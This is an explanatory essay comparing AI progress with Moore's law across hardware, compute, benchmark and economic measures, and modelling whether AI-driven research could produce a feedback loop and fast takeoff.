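# Has AI Progress Outpaced Moore's Law, and What Would That Say About Feedback Loops and Fast Takeoff?

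## What is being compared, and why it bears on fast takeoff

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors, the small switches that make up a computer's circuits, on a chip doubles about every two years. Because this doubling continued for half a century, Moore's law became the usual yardstick for fast technical progress. People often say that artificial intelligence (AI) has beaten it, but they measure AI progress in different ways. Discover's *AI Machines Have Beaten Moore's Law Over the Last Decade* is about the computing performance of AI machines. Other comparisons use the money that companies spend on AI, test scores, or the work that AI does for people. The claim can be true for some of these measures and not others.

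The comparison also bears on the dispute over fast takeoff. If AI systems can help build better AI systems, each improvement might speed up the next, and some researchers expect this to carry AI from roughly human level to far beyond it within a few years or even months. Sceptics reply that progress so far does not look like the start of such a process.

### Moore's law and its variants

Moore's original statement, in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), was about cost. He reasoned that adding components to a circuit at first makes each one cheaper, because they share the same piece of silicon and the same package. But more complex circuits are more often defective, so past some point the cost per component rises again. In any given year, then, some number of components per circuit gives the lowest cost per component. In 1965 that number was about 50. Moore observed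 that it had roughly doubled each year and expected this to continue for at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew his trend line through only five points.

Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, attributed the growth in complexity since 1959, about 65,000-fold, to three sources. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for a factor of about 32, or about 640 together. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to clever design, mostly to packing components into space that earlier circuits had wasted. He thought design could contribute at most another factor of four. The other two sources would continue, so he expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. This revised rate is what most people now mean by Moore's law.

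Moore's law is also defined more loosely. Intel's *Press Kit* adds that the doubling comes "with minimal rise in cost", and many writers apply the name to computing speed. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* separates transistor counts from computing capacity. It reports that the capacity of personal computers doubled every 1.5 years between 1975 and 2009, which is the 18-month figure often presented as Moore's law. Discover even describes supercomputers whose performance doubled about every 14 months as keeping in line with the law. A claim to have beaten Moore's law therefore depends partly on which version is meant, and here it means the two-year doubling of transistor counts.

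### Doubling times and what a dollar buys

Some sources give growth as a doubling time and others as a yearly factor. If one doubling takes d months, a year contains 12/d doublings, so the yearly factor is 2^(12/d). A doubling time of 24 months gives a yearly factor of 2^0.5, or 1.41. A doubling time of 16 months gives 2^0.75, or 1.68, and one of 4 months gives 2^3, or 8. After two years, the three quantities have grown by factors of 2, 2.8 and 64.

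For anyone who trains AI models, price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys, matters more than transistor counts, because a chip with twice the transistors may also cost twice as much. *Trends in GPU price-performance*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, covers 470 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing for AI) released between 2006 and 2021. Their performance per dollar grew by a factor of 1.33 a year, doubling every 2.46 years. For the 26 GPUs in the dataset that machine-learning researchers commonly used, it grew by a factor of 1.40 a year, doubling every 2.07 years. The difference is not statistically significant, and Epoch AI trusts the slower rate more, partly because laboratories may have bought better chips over time. Both rates are slightly slower than Moore's law.

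Growth since then looks somewhat faster. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* puts it at 49% a year since 2023 after inflation, or a doubling every 1.7 years. Unlike the older measure, this one averages over all the AI chips sold in each quarter, weighted by spending, and adjusts for the number formats in which chips calculate. The 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66% a year, which includes the 41% of Moore's law. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of Nvidia chips. Overall, AI hardware has improved per dollar at about the pace of Moore's law, a little slower before 2021 and perhaps a little faster recently, so claims that AI has far outpaced Moore's law must refer to something else.

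### Four things called AI progress

"AI progress" can mean more spending on compute, better hardware, better algorithms or more useful results. These have very different growth rates, but writers often switch between them without saying so.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has far outpaced Moore's law, mainly because companies have bought more chips and run them for longer. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, reports that training compute for the most advanced language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year. Multiplying 3.5 by the 1.49 for hardware gives 5.2, close to the growth in compute. The series do not cover the same years, so the match is rough, but it shows that about three quarters of the growth,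 on a logarithmic scale, comes from higher spending. Growth from this source can continue only while budgets grow.

Improvements in algorithmic efficiency, which let a model reach a fixed level of performance with less compute, are harder to observe because no price list records them. Prices for a fixed level of performance give a hint, but they also reflect cheaper hardware. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It also found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required more expensive models, so a record score need not mean a better score per dollar.

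Finally, usefulness is the value of what AI systems do for their users. Test scores are often used as a proxy for it, but they do not convert into a growth rate comparable to Moore's law. For example, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, but a rise from 140 to 154 is not a 10% gain in anything a user would notice. Our World in Data similarly notes that a doubling of transistors does not in itself matter in people's lives, but the capacity of their computers does.

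The table sets the rates for chips, money and compute side by side. The last column assumes that each rate holds for five years.

| Quantity | Doubling time | Yearly factor | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law as of 1965 | 1 year | 2 | 32 times |
| Moore's law as revised in 1975 | 2 years | 1.41 | 5.7 times |
| GPU price-performance, 2006–2021 | 2.46 years | 1.33 | 4.1 times |
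| AI chip price-performance since 2023 | 1.7 years | 1.49 | 7.3 times |
| Cost of training frontier models | 6.6 months | 3.5 | 525 times |
| Training compute of frontier language models since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5 | 3,125 times |

### The feedback loop and fast takeoff

None of these rates requires AI to help improve itself, because people can buy more chips, design better ones and invent better algorithms without it. A feedback loop exists to the extent that AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

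The idea goes back to the British mathematician Irving John Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The passage is reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, and Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, quotes it at the start of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

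Good's passage begins with a machine that already surpasses people and does not address how much harder each further improvement might be. Much of the debate is now about that question. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* weighs two opposing forces. AI systems that do AI research add to the research effort, and better systems add more. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, drawing on a report by the researcher Tom Davidson, describes the feedback loop this way: better software makes more effective use of computers, which allows more software research, which yields better software. This loop can diverge, or it can converge, with each round bringing less improvement than the one before, so a feedback loop does not guarantee an explosion.

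A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within months or, at most, a few years. *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis*, a digest of a sceptical paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, describes the singularity hypothesis in much the same terms. Some forecasts of "takeoff" cover a different stretch. Davidson's median of 2.9 years (80% interval 0.8 to 12.5 years) is for the transition from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, which ends at about the point where a fast takeoff, as defined here, would begin.

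### From slow progress to doubts about takeoff

In *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum dated 6 April 2025, Yarrow (2025) argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across intellectual work, would not exist by 2030 or be imminent then. One reason was that progress did not look like "a fast exponential trend, faster than Moore's law" that could lead up to an intelligence explosion. Yarrow granted that training compute and the cost of running models were probably changing faster than Moore's law, but thought the models' intelligence was not.

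Ben West, another forum user, objected within hours that Moore's law is one doubling every two years, whereas the length of task that AI can complete had been doubling about four times in two years. He asked which benchmarks showed a trend slower than Moore's law. Yarrow answered with ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy, on which a series of models from GPT-2 to o3-mini had scored zero. Yarrow had taken these scores from a blog post of 24 March, and another participant in the thread under *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* disputed some of the zeros. West replied on 8 April that one model had scored 0.8% and a successor 4% about a year later, which is more than two doublings in a year, though he called forecasting from so few points "cursed".

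The next day Yarrow conceded that Moore's law is not impressive over a short period and becomes so only by compounding over decades. Yarrow's example was that someone who eats one sandwich today and two tomorrow has easily beaten it. West then asked what the original sentence was meant to imply, since almost everyone agrees that AGI by 2030 would take growth faster than Moore's law. On 10 April Yarrow proposed a new wording that dropped Moore's law but kept the conclusion that progress was "not fast enough to lay the groundwork for an intelligence explosion" within about five years.

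In the same thread, Yarrow suggested judging AI's usefulness by the profit its users make when it displaces human labour. Yarrow guessed that this profit had grown much more slowly than Moore's law, but doubted that anyone had measured it accurately. The commenter calebp replied that OpenAI's revenue had grown faster, and Yarrow objected that a vendor's revenue is not its customers' profit.

Yarrow never set the reasoning about takeoff out step by step. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines?*, from an organisation that gives career advice, offers a related picture of steady progress, in which AI has "gradually but relentlessly been getting a bit more useful every month". A later note to the same article adds that in early 2026 many experts suddenly began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion. Put as premises, the sceptical argument runs:

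1. If a strong feedback loop were at work, one that could lead to a fast takeoff, progress in AI would visibly accelerate.
2. No such acceleration is visible.
3. So a strong feedback loop, and with it a fast takeoff, is less likely.

The conclusion lowers the odds of a fast takeoff but does not rule one out. Premise 1 is about acceleration, which here means doubling in less and less time. None of the premises is about pace as such, which is what a comparison with Moore's law measures. A quantity that doubles every four months, year after year, grows much faster than Moore's law without accelerating in this sense. If the doubling time shrinks from six years to four and then to three, the quantity is accelerating, even though it grows more slowly than Moore's law throughout. The premises are also not about the present level of AI. Yarrow complained in the same thread that the theory of a very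 fast takeoff is compatible with almost any level of performance today, and that people had argued for it long before ChatGPT.

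## What a measure of usefulness would need

Usefulness has no unit that people can count the way they count transistors on a chip. Before they can claim that AI has become twice as useful, or that its usefulness grows faster than Moore's law, they have to choose a scale, and that choice may determine the answer.

### Why a doubling needs a true zero

A doubling has meaning only on a scale with a true zero. Weight has one, so an object that weighs twice as much as another in kilograms also weighs twice as much in pounds. The zero of the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water, so 20°C is not twice as warm as 10°C. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, which is a different ratio.

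Most scores for AI systems behave more like temperatures. A score of 0% means that a system got nothing right on one particular test, not that it has no ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that the early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing earns about 25%. Ratios are also unreliable near the top of the scale, where a rise from 90% to 99% increases the score by a tenth but removes nine tenths of the errors. Likewise, Yarrow's zeros on ARC-AGI-2 do not show that the models failed to improve, and West's rise from 0.8% to 4% does not show that a model became five times as intelligent.

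Elo ratings rank chess players by their results against each other, and only the difference between two players' ratings affects the predicted result. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 76%, whether the players have 1,200 and 1,000 points or 2,800 and 2,600. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction, so having twice the rating doesn't mean a player is twice as good.

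The ECI has the same property. Its formula for the expected score of model m on benchmark b is σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b is how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The predictions stay the same if we add the same amount to every capability and difficulty, or if we multiply them all by some number and divide the slopes by it. The data therefore don't determine a zero or a unit, and Ho and colleagues chose both by convention, using one benchmark, WinoGrande, as the reference. Because the zero is arbitrary, ratios between scores are meaningless and change with the scale. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 has 2.65 points and the June 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 1.81, a ratio of 1.46. For the published index, Epoch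 AI set the same two models to 150 and 130, a ratio of 1.15.

Differences between scores can still be informative. Epoch AI calls absolute ECI values "meaningless by themselves", but intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. If it is, we can say that capability rose twice as fast in one year as in another, because that comparison doesn't depend on the scale's zero point or unit. Such an index could therefore show acceleration, even though it can't show that one model is twice as capable as another.

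### One rise in task length, several growth rates

The time horizon appears to avoid this problem, because minutes have a true zero. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), from METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, gives 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is a 61-fold rise in 29 months, or 5.9 doublings (2^5.9 is about 61), which works out to one every 4.9 months.

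These figures measure task length. To estimate usefulness from them, we also need to know how an AI system's value depends on the length of the tasks it can do. The table converts the same 61-fold rise in task length into usefulness under five assumptions about this relationship.

| If usefulness rises with | Gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| the square of task length | about 3,700 times | 2.4 months |
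| task length itself | 61 times | 4.9 months |
| the square root of task length | 7.8 times | 9.8 months |
| the fifth root of task length | 2.3 times | 24 months |
| the number of doublings in task length | 5.9 equal steps | no fixed doubling time |

Several of these are defensible. The square might be right if a system that can finish a whole project is worth far more than one that can do only the parts, since nobody then has to divide up the work and reassemble it. A root might be right if most work comes in short pieces, so that longer horizons add little. The fifth root happens to give the pace of Moore's law. In the last row usefulness rises in a straight line, and any ratio again depends on where zero is set. The base-2 logarithm of the horizon rises from 1.8 to 7.7, a factor of 4.3, if the horizon is measured in minutes, but from 7.7 to 13.6, a factor of 1.8, if it is measured in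 seconds.

If task length doubles at a steady rate and usefulness is a square or root of it, usefulness grows at a different pace but does not accelerate, because its doubling time is also constant. Other relationships can produce acceleration. Suppose customers pay only for systems that can complete a full day's work. Usefulness would then stay near zero for years and shoot up when task length passed eight hours, even though task length had grown at the same rate throughout. The same history of task lengths can therefore imply explosive, steady or slow growth in usefulness, depending on how the two are related.

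Whether AI progress is "linear" or "exponential" depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Ho and colleagues found that a model's time horizon is roughly exp(3.69 × C − 4.58), where C is its capability score. This formula accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The best capability score has risen linearly, by about 0.55 a year, and by the formula the corresponding time horizon grows 7.6-fold every year.

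Measurement error also affects the answer, but it matters less here. METR gives 95% intervals of 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for GPT-4 and 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5. Its older set of tasks gave 5.4 and 138 minutes for the same models, a 26-fold rise. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%, which could bring GPT-5 down to 139 minutes and the rise to 40-fold. These corrections change the answer by a factor of about two, while the choice between a square and a fifth root changes it by a factor of more than a thousand.

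METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by one of the original horizon study's main authors, warns against inferring usefulness from the horizon at all. Doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work that AI automates. Even if a system needs human help half as often, its failures may be more complex and take longer to fix. Some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between how much a job paid and how often a model succeeded at it. Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. METR found them to be 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

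*The “Length” of “Horizons”* goes further and doubts that human working time can serve as a common unit of difficulty for tasks as different as doing a huge calculation and persuading a head of state. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI*, raised the more practical puzzle of why the work AI had automated lagged far behind its results on METR's tests, where the best systems could already do roughly hour-long tasks half the time.

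### What exponential computing power has bought

Computing power grew exponentially for decades under Moore's law, but that doesn't show whether the things people use it for improved as fast. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) uses records from two games and three economically important applications to estimate how much performance improved with each tenfold increase in computing power.

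| Domain | Measure of performance | Gain per tenfold increase | Variation explained | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather, three days ahead | Temperature error | 0.33°F less | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | Match to the real structure, 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Wells that are not dry | 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

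In every case, exponential growth in computing power produced roughly linear gains. The American weather agency NOAA increased its computing power nearly a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017. The error in its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017.

The evidence is uneven. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 publications on protein folding but could extract the computing power for only five systems. They had meant to study four oil companies, but two had too few data points and they distrusted the figures for Chevron, which left only BP. The BP estimate also corrects for a trend of drilling getting harder by 14 percentage points a year. To argue that computing power caused the gains, they rely mainly on experiments by engineers in each field, such as NOAA's tests of whether a longer calculation gives a better forecast.

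They also tried a power law, in which each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies performance by a constant factor instead of adding a constant amount. It fits somewhat worse for chess and oil, better for Go, and about equally well for the rest. The exponents are small, from 0.02 to 0.11. With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the computing power raises performance by only 12%. The data don't show which curve is right, but under either one, each further tenfold increase improves performance on these measures only a little.

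The results could still be worth a lot, because the size of a gain depends on the scale used to measure it. By the usual Elo formula, a gain of 242 points multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about four. Measured in odds instead of points, exponential growth in computing power produced exponential gains in chess. For oil, the gain is linear in percentage points but can still save a lot of money. Thompson and colleagues cite an average cost of $650 million for an offshore well. If the success rate rises by 43 percentage points, a company that drills 100 such wells avoids 43 dry ones, which would have cost about $28 billion.

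Thompson and colleagues expect progress in many fields to slow when Moore's law no longer makes computing cheaper. Exponentially more computing power would then cost exponentially more money, and few buyers would find the next improvement worth its price. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, starts from a similar relationship between spending and progress but expects investment to keep growing.

### Altman's claims about intelligence and value

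In *Three Observations*, Altman (2025) first claims that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". By this rule, each equal step in intelligence takes, say, ten times the resources of the step before. Second, he says the price of a given level of AI falls tenfold every year. Third, he says the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature", so he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

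He needs the third claim to explain why investors would keep spending more. If each step in intelligence cost ten times as much as the last but only doubled the value, they would soon lose interest. If each step multiplied the value by ten, they would break even. Super-exponential growth means that the multiplier itself keeps rising, for instance from 2 to 4 to 8 to 16. The fourth step would then cost ten times as much as the third but bring 16 times the value, so larger investments would pay better than smaller ones.

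For the first claim, Altman cites scaling laws, which link a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Performance here means loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rather than intelligence. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) gives the relationship as L ≈ E + K × C^(−κ), where L is loss, C is training compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute can lower, and K is a constant. With Lu's illustrative value of 0.063 for κ, ten times the compute removes about 14% of the loss above the floor. Over a moderate range, this curve is hard to tell from a logarithm, but the loss eventually flattens out, while a logarithm rises without limit.

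Capability scores rose in a straight line while compute grew exponentially, which fits the first claim. But training methods improved in the same years, so compute can't account for the whole rise. The claim would have better support if researchers chose a capability scale in advance, trained models by the same methods with different amounts of compute, and found that each tenfold increase in compute produced the same gain.

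The third claim needs a different kind of evidence. Someone would have to measure what users gain from AI at several equally spaced levels of intelligence, and find that each step up multiplies the gain by more than the step before. Altman offers no such data. His claim also depends on how the levels are spaced, since stretching the intelligence scale can turn super-exponential growth into ordinary exponential growth. Comparing value directly with resources would avoid this problem because it doesn't require an intelligence scale. It would also address the disagreement between Altman and Thompson and colleagues, who both accept that equal gains in performance take exponentially more resources but differ over whether the gains will continue to be worth those resources.

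### How economists measure value

Economists have long had to compare products that change beyond recognition. One solution is to track the price of what the products provide, such as light, instead of the prices of the products themselves, such as candles and bulbs. The economist William Nordhaus measured the price of light by how many hours people had to work to pay for a fixed amount of it. According to Human Progress' *Lighting costs near nothing now*, he estimated that 1,000 lumen-hours of light took 5.4 hours of work in 1800, 0.22 hours in 1900 and 0.00012 hours in 1992, a 45,000-fold fall. Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality*, calculated that conventional price indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light since the start of the nineteenth century by a factor of 900 to 1,600.

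Nordhaus applied the same idea to computing. The Shape of Code's *How has the price of a computer changed over time* (2025) explains that this approach is useful because the cost of a basic operation, such as a numerical calculation, can be compared across very different machines. Nordhaus (2002), in *The Progress of Computing*, found that performance per unit of labour or per inflation-adjusted dollar had improved by a factor of 1 trillion to 5 trillion since 1900, or 30% to 35% a year. Growth was much faster after the Second World War, averaging 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. The published version, Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, puts the total improvement since manual calculation at a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion, depending on the standard used. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computation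 was still falling rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

Hours of labour have a true zero, so ratios between them are meaningful. For AI, the method would track the cost of a fixed piece of work, such as translating a contract to a given standard. However, it cannot account for work that no earlier system could do at any price, and a fall in cost is not an equal rise in benefit. Light that is 45,000 times cheaper does not make anyone 45,000 times better off, because people light the most important hours first and value each additional lamp less.

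A quality-adjusted price index extends the approach to products whose features change. If a subscription stays at $20 a month and statisticians judge the service to be 50% better, the adjusted price falls to $13.33. That judgement is difficult to make. Thompson and colleagues note that official statistics adjust computer prices using a speed benchmark, which assumes that computing power is worth the same in every use. Evidence from their own five domains suggests that its value varies. An AI index that measured quality by test scores would bring back the scale problem.

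Consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it, comes closest to usefulness as users experience it. Researchers can estimate it by offering people money to go without the product for a month and finding the smallest sum they would accept. Someone who would refuse $50 but take $60 to give up a free chatbot values a month of it at between $50 and $60. These estimates are in dollars, so they have a true zero and researchers can add them up across users.

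These estimates still need careful reading. Someone who has a second chatbot will give up the first for very little money, so asking about one product gives a much lower figure than asking about all AI systems. Richer people ask for more money to give up a product, and people who have come to depend on it may ask for more even if it has not improved. Total surplus can also double because twice as many people use AI, even if each gains no more than before. The method also leaves out effects on people other than users, including workers whom the product replaces.

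### Choosing a measure that could reveal a feedback loop

No single measure suits every purpose. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, argued that anyone who models progress should state the model's purpose and the inputs behind each result. A program may perform differently on an ordinary computer than on the world's largest cluster, and either result may matter. Human help is also an input. If a novice can get a result that used to take a graduate student's labour, the system has improved even though its score has not.

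These points matter when looking for a feedback loop, because more chips can also make a score rise faster. Acceleration is hard to detect statistically, too. Epoch AI notes that its work on detecting acceleration in capability scores assumed growth speeds up on a single date, whereas a real acceleration might be gradual.

Uplift is how many times faster or more productive people are with AI than without it. Measuring it among AI researchers gets at the feedback loop more directly. According to METR, one cannot simply convert a time horizon into a research speedup. Measuring the speedup requires recording how long researchers spend prompting, waiting, checking the output and writing code themselves, and METR suggests using screen recordings or coding-tool logs.

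The table compares these measures, along with vendors' revenue, which calebp and Yarrow argued about.

| Measure | What it holds fixed | Do ratios mean anything? | How it can mislead | Could it reveal a feedback loop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | The test | Not as ratios of ability | Models bunch together near 0% and 100% | Rarely, since each test covers a short stretch of progress |
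| Elo rating | The game and the pool of opponents | No, only differences do | Equal steps may differ greatly in value | Only as a steeper rise, which more compute can also cause |
| ECI | The statistical model that links the benchmarks | No, only differences do | Developers can train for the benchmarks | As a steeper rise, with the same ambiguity |
| Time horizon | The success rate and the kind of task | Yes for task length, no for usefulness | Long tasks are few, and results vary by field | As shorter doubling times, with the same ambiguity |
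| Labour cost of a fixed task | The task and its standard | Yes, for cost | It leaves out work that has only just become possible | Partly, since cheaper chips also lower the cost |
| Quality-adjusted price | The quality of the product | Yes, if the adjustment is right | The adjustment may rest on test scores | Weakly, for the same reason |
| Consumer surplus | The users and their alternatives | Yes, in money | Habit and income affect the answers | Weakly, since most users do no AI research |
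| Vendors' revenue | Nothing | Yes, in money | It mixes price, number of customers and benefit | Weakly, since sales can grow without better AI |
| Uplift in AI research | The research task and the researchers' skill | Yes, for working time | Faster tasks need not mean faster projects | Most directly, though only for AI's contribution to research and not for the progress that results |

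## Models of the feedback loop and the trace it would leave

Economists use Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation to weigh the growing research effort against the growing difficulty of further improvements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to AI.

### The growth equation

Let A be software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a fixed set of computers can do, and let R be research input, such as the number of researchers. Then

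growth rate of A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

where c is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ captures duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make progress only 1.5 times as fast, because some of them do the same work. The exponent β captures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A lowers the growth rate by 29% unless research input rises.

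Suppose people do all the research and their number grows at a steady rate n. Adding researchers raises A's growth rate at a rate of λn, while the rising level of A lowers it at a rate of β times A's growth rate. These effects cancel when A grows at λn/β. If A grew any faster, ideas would get harder to find faster than new researchers could make up for, and growth would slow until the two effects balanced again. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, a research workforce that grows 2.5-fold a year makes A grow threefold a year. If the workforce stopped growing, A would keep rising, but more and more slowly.

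The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research. When research input grows at a constant rate, cumulative research input grows at the same rate, so A doubles r times each time cumulative research input doubles.

Suppose that AI does all the research and the hardware stays the same. Each doubling of A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for R in the equation makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth therefore speeds up as A rises if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is above 1. With β = 0.5, each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last if λ is 0.6, and 1.07 times as long if λ is 0.4. The table shows both cases and the borderline between them, all starting with a doubling time of six months.

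| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Fifth doubling | 7.9 months | 6 months | 4.5 months |
| Tenth doubling | 11.2 months | 6 months | 3.2 months |
| Time for all ten | 7 years | 5 years | 3.7 years |

When r is 1.2, A in the equation goes to infinity after about seven and a half years, but the first few doublings look much the same in all three columns.

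*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) illustrates the threshold with imaginary AI researchers that each write one paper a month. A single researcher needs two months to write the two papers that double efficiency, after which the same hardware can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the next two doublings take 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 50% more papers than the last, the next doubling takes 1.5 months, later ones are faster still, and efficiency becomes infinite eight months after the start. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the work needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two.

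A loop that fizzles can still be fast for a while. Eth and Davidson guess that full automation could cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two, because companies could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. If it fell to one month and r was 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, but efficiency would still rise about 30-fold within a year. How far software gets also depends on how close it already is to its limits, which is a separate parameter in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

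### When AI does part of the research

So far, AI has taken over only some research tasks. Amdahl's formula, which comes from the design of parallel computers, gives the effect of speeding up part of a job. If AI does a fraction f of the work at k times human speed, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If AI does 80% of the work at ten times human speed, its share takes 8% of the original time and the human share still takes 20%. The job takes 28% of the time it used to, a speed-up of 3.6. Even infinitely fast AI could raise this only to 5, because people would still do their 20%. When AI is very fast, most of the gain comes from automating the last few percent of the work. At a hundred times human speed, automating 80% gives a speed-up of 4.8, automating 95% gives 17, and automating everything gives 100. Slow gains during partial automation are therefore weak evidence of what full automation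 would bring.

If a speed-up of 3.6 counts as 3.6 times the research input and λ is 0.6, the growth rate of software efficiency, A, rises only 2.1-fold at first. It then falls back because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. In the example of a workforce that grows 2.5-fold a year, if AI took over no further tasks, efficiency growth would be about 45% above its old rate after one year and 22% above it after two. Growth would eventually return to its old rate, leaving efficiency 4.6 times as high as it would otherwise have been.

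AI may also improve some parts of the software but not others. Cunningham and colleagues consider two necessary processes that both use compute. If each uses half the total and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total falls by only 45%. They call the result a growth spurt, since progress stalls once the process that AI cannot improve uses nearly all the compute. Some processes also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

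*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. It starts from several researchers' complaint that AI agents contribute to advanced research on their own but pick only the low-hanging fruit. If so, a burst of improvements from a new model may end quickly, even if the model is good at the kind of improvement it can find.

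### Experiments, training runs and chips

AI systems that do research need computing power to run experiments as well as to run themselves. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If the number of experiments has to grow along with the number of ideas, a million additional AI researchers would mostly wait for chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to use changes in the relative prices of research labour and experiment compute to estimate how well the labour can replace the compute, but their results were inconclusive.

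Eth and Davidson think this limit would slow the loop without necessarily stopping it. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same hardware can run more experiments. Small experiments can also replace large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But Eth and Davidson also think estimates based on past data may be too optimistic. As computing power grew, researchers could look for algorithms that worked only at the new scale, where nobody had found the easy ideas yet. With fixed hardware, they would lose that supply.

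Cunningham and colleagues write an extreme version of this problem as C = min(A, T) · T, where C is capability, A is the level of algorithms, and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T, after which further improvements have no effect until T increases. They don't claim that AI works this way, but they cite evidence that algorithmic progress has helped large models more than small ones.

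Training time is another limit, since the most advanced systems have taken months to train. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. A 30-fold gain, for example, could cut training time to a third and make the model ten times as large in compute terms. The runs would have to keep getting shorter, however. According to Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, growth cannot become infinite in finite time unless the time each cycle of the loop takes rapidly approaches zero. Even without that, growth could still be faster than exponential.

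Two further loops pass through hardware. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* distinguishes a chip technology loop, in which AI does the kind of design work done at Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, from a chip production loop, in which AI and robots build more chips. Both would relieve the shortage of compute, but they take longer than changing software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* says all the loops together would very likely accelerate eventually, even if software alone could not.

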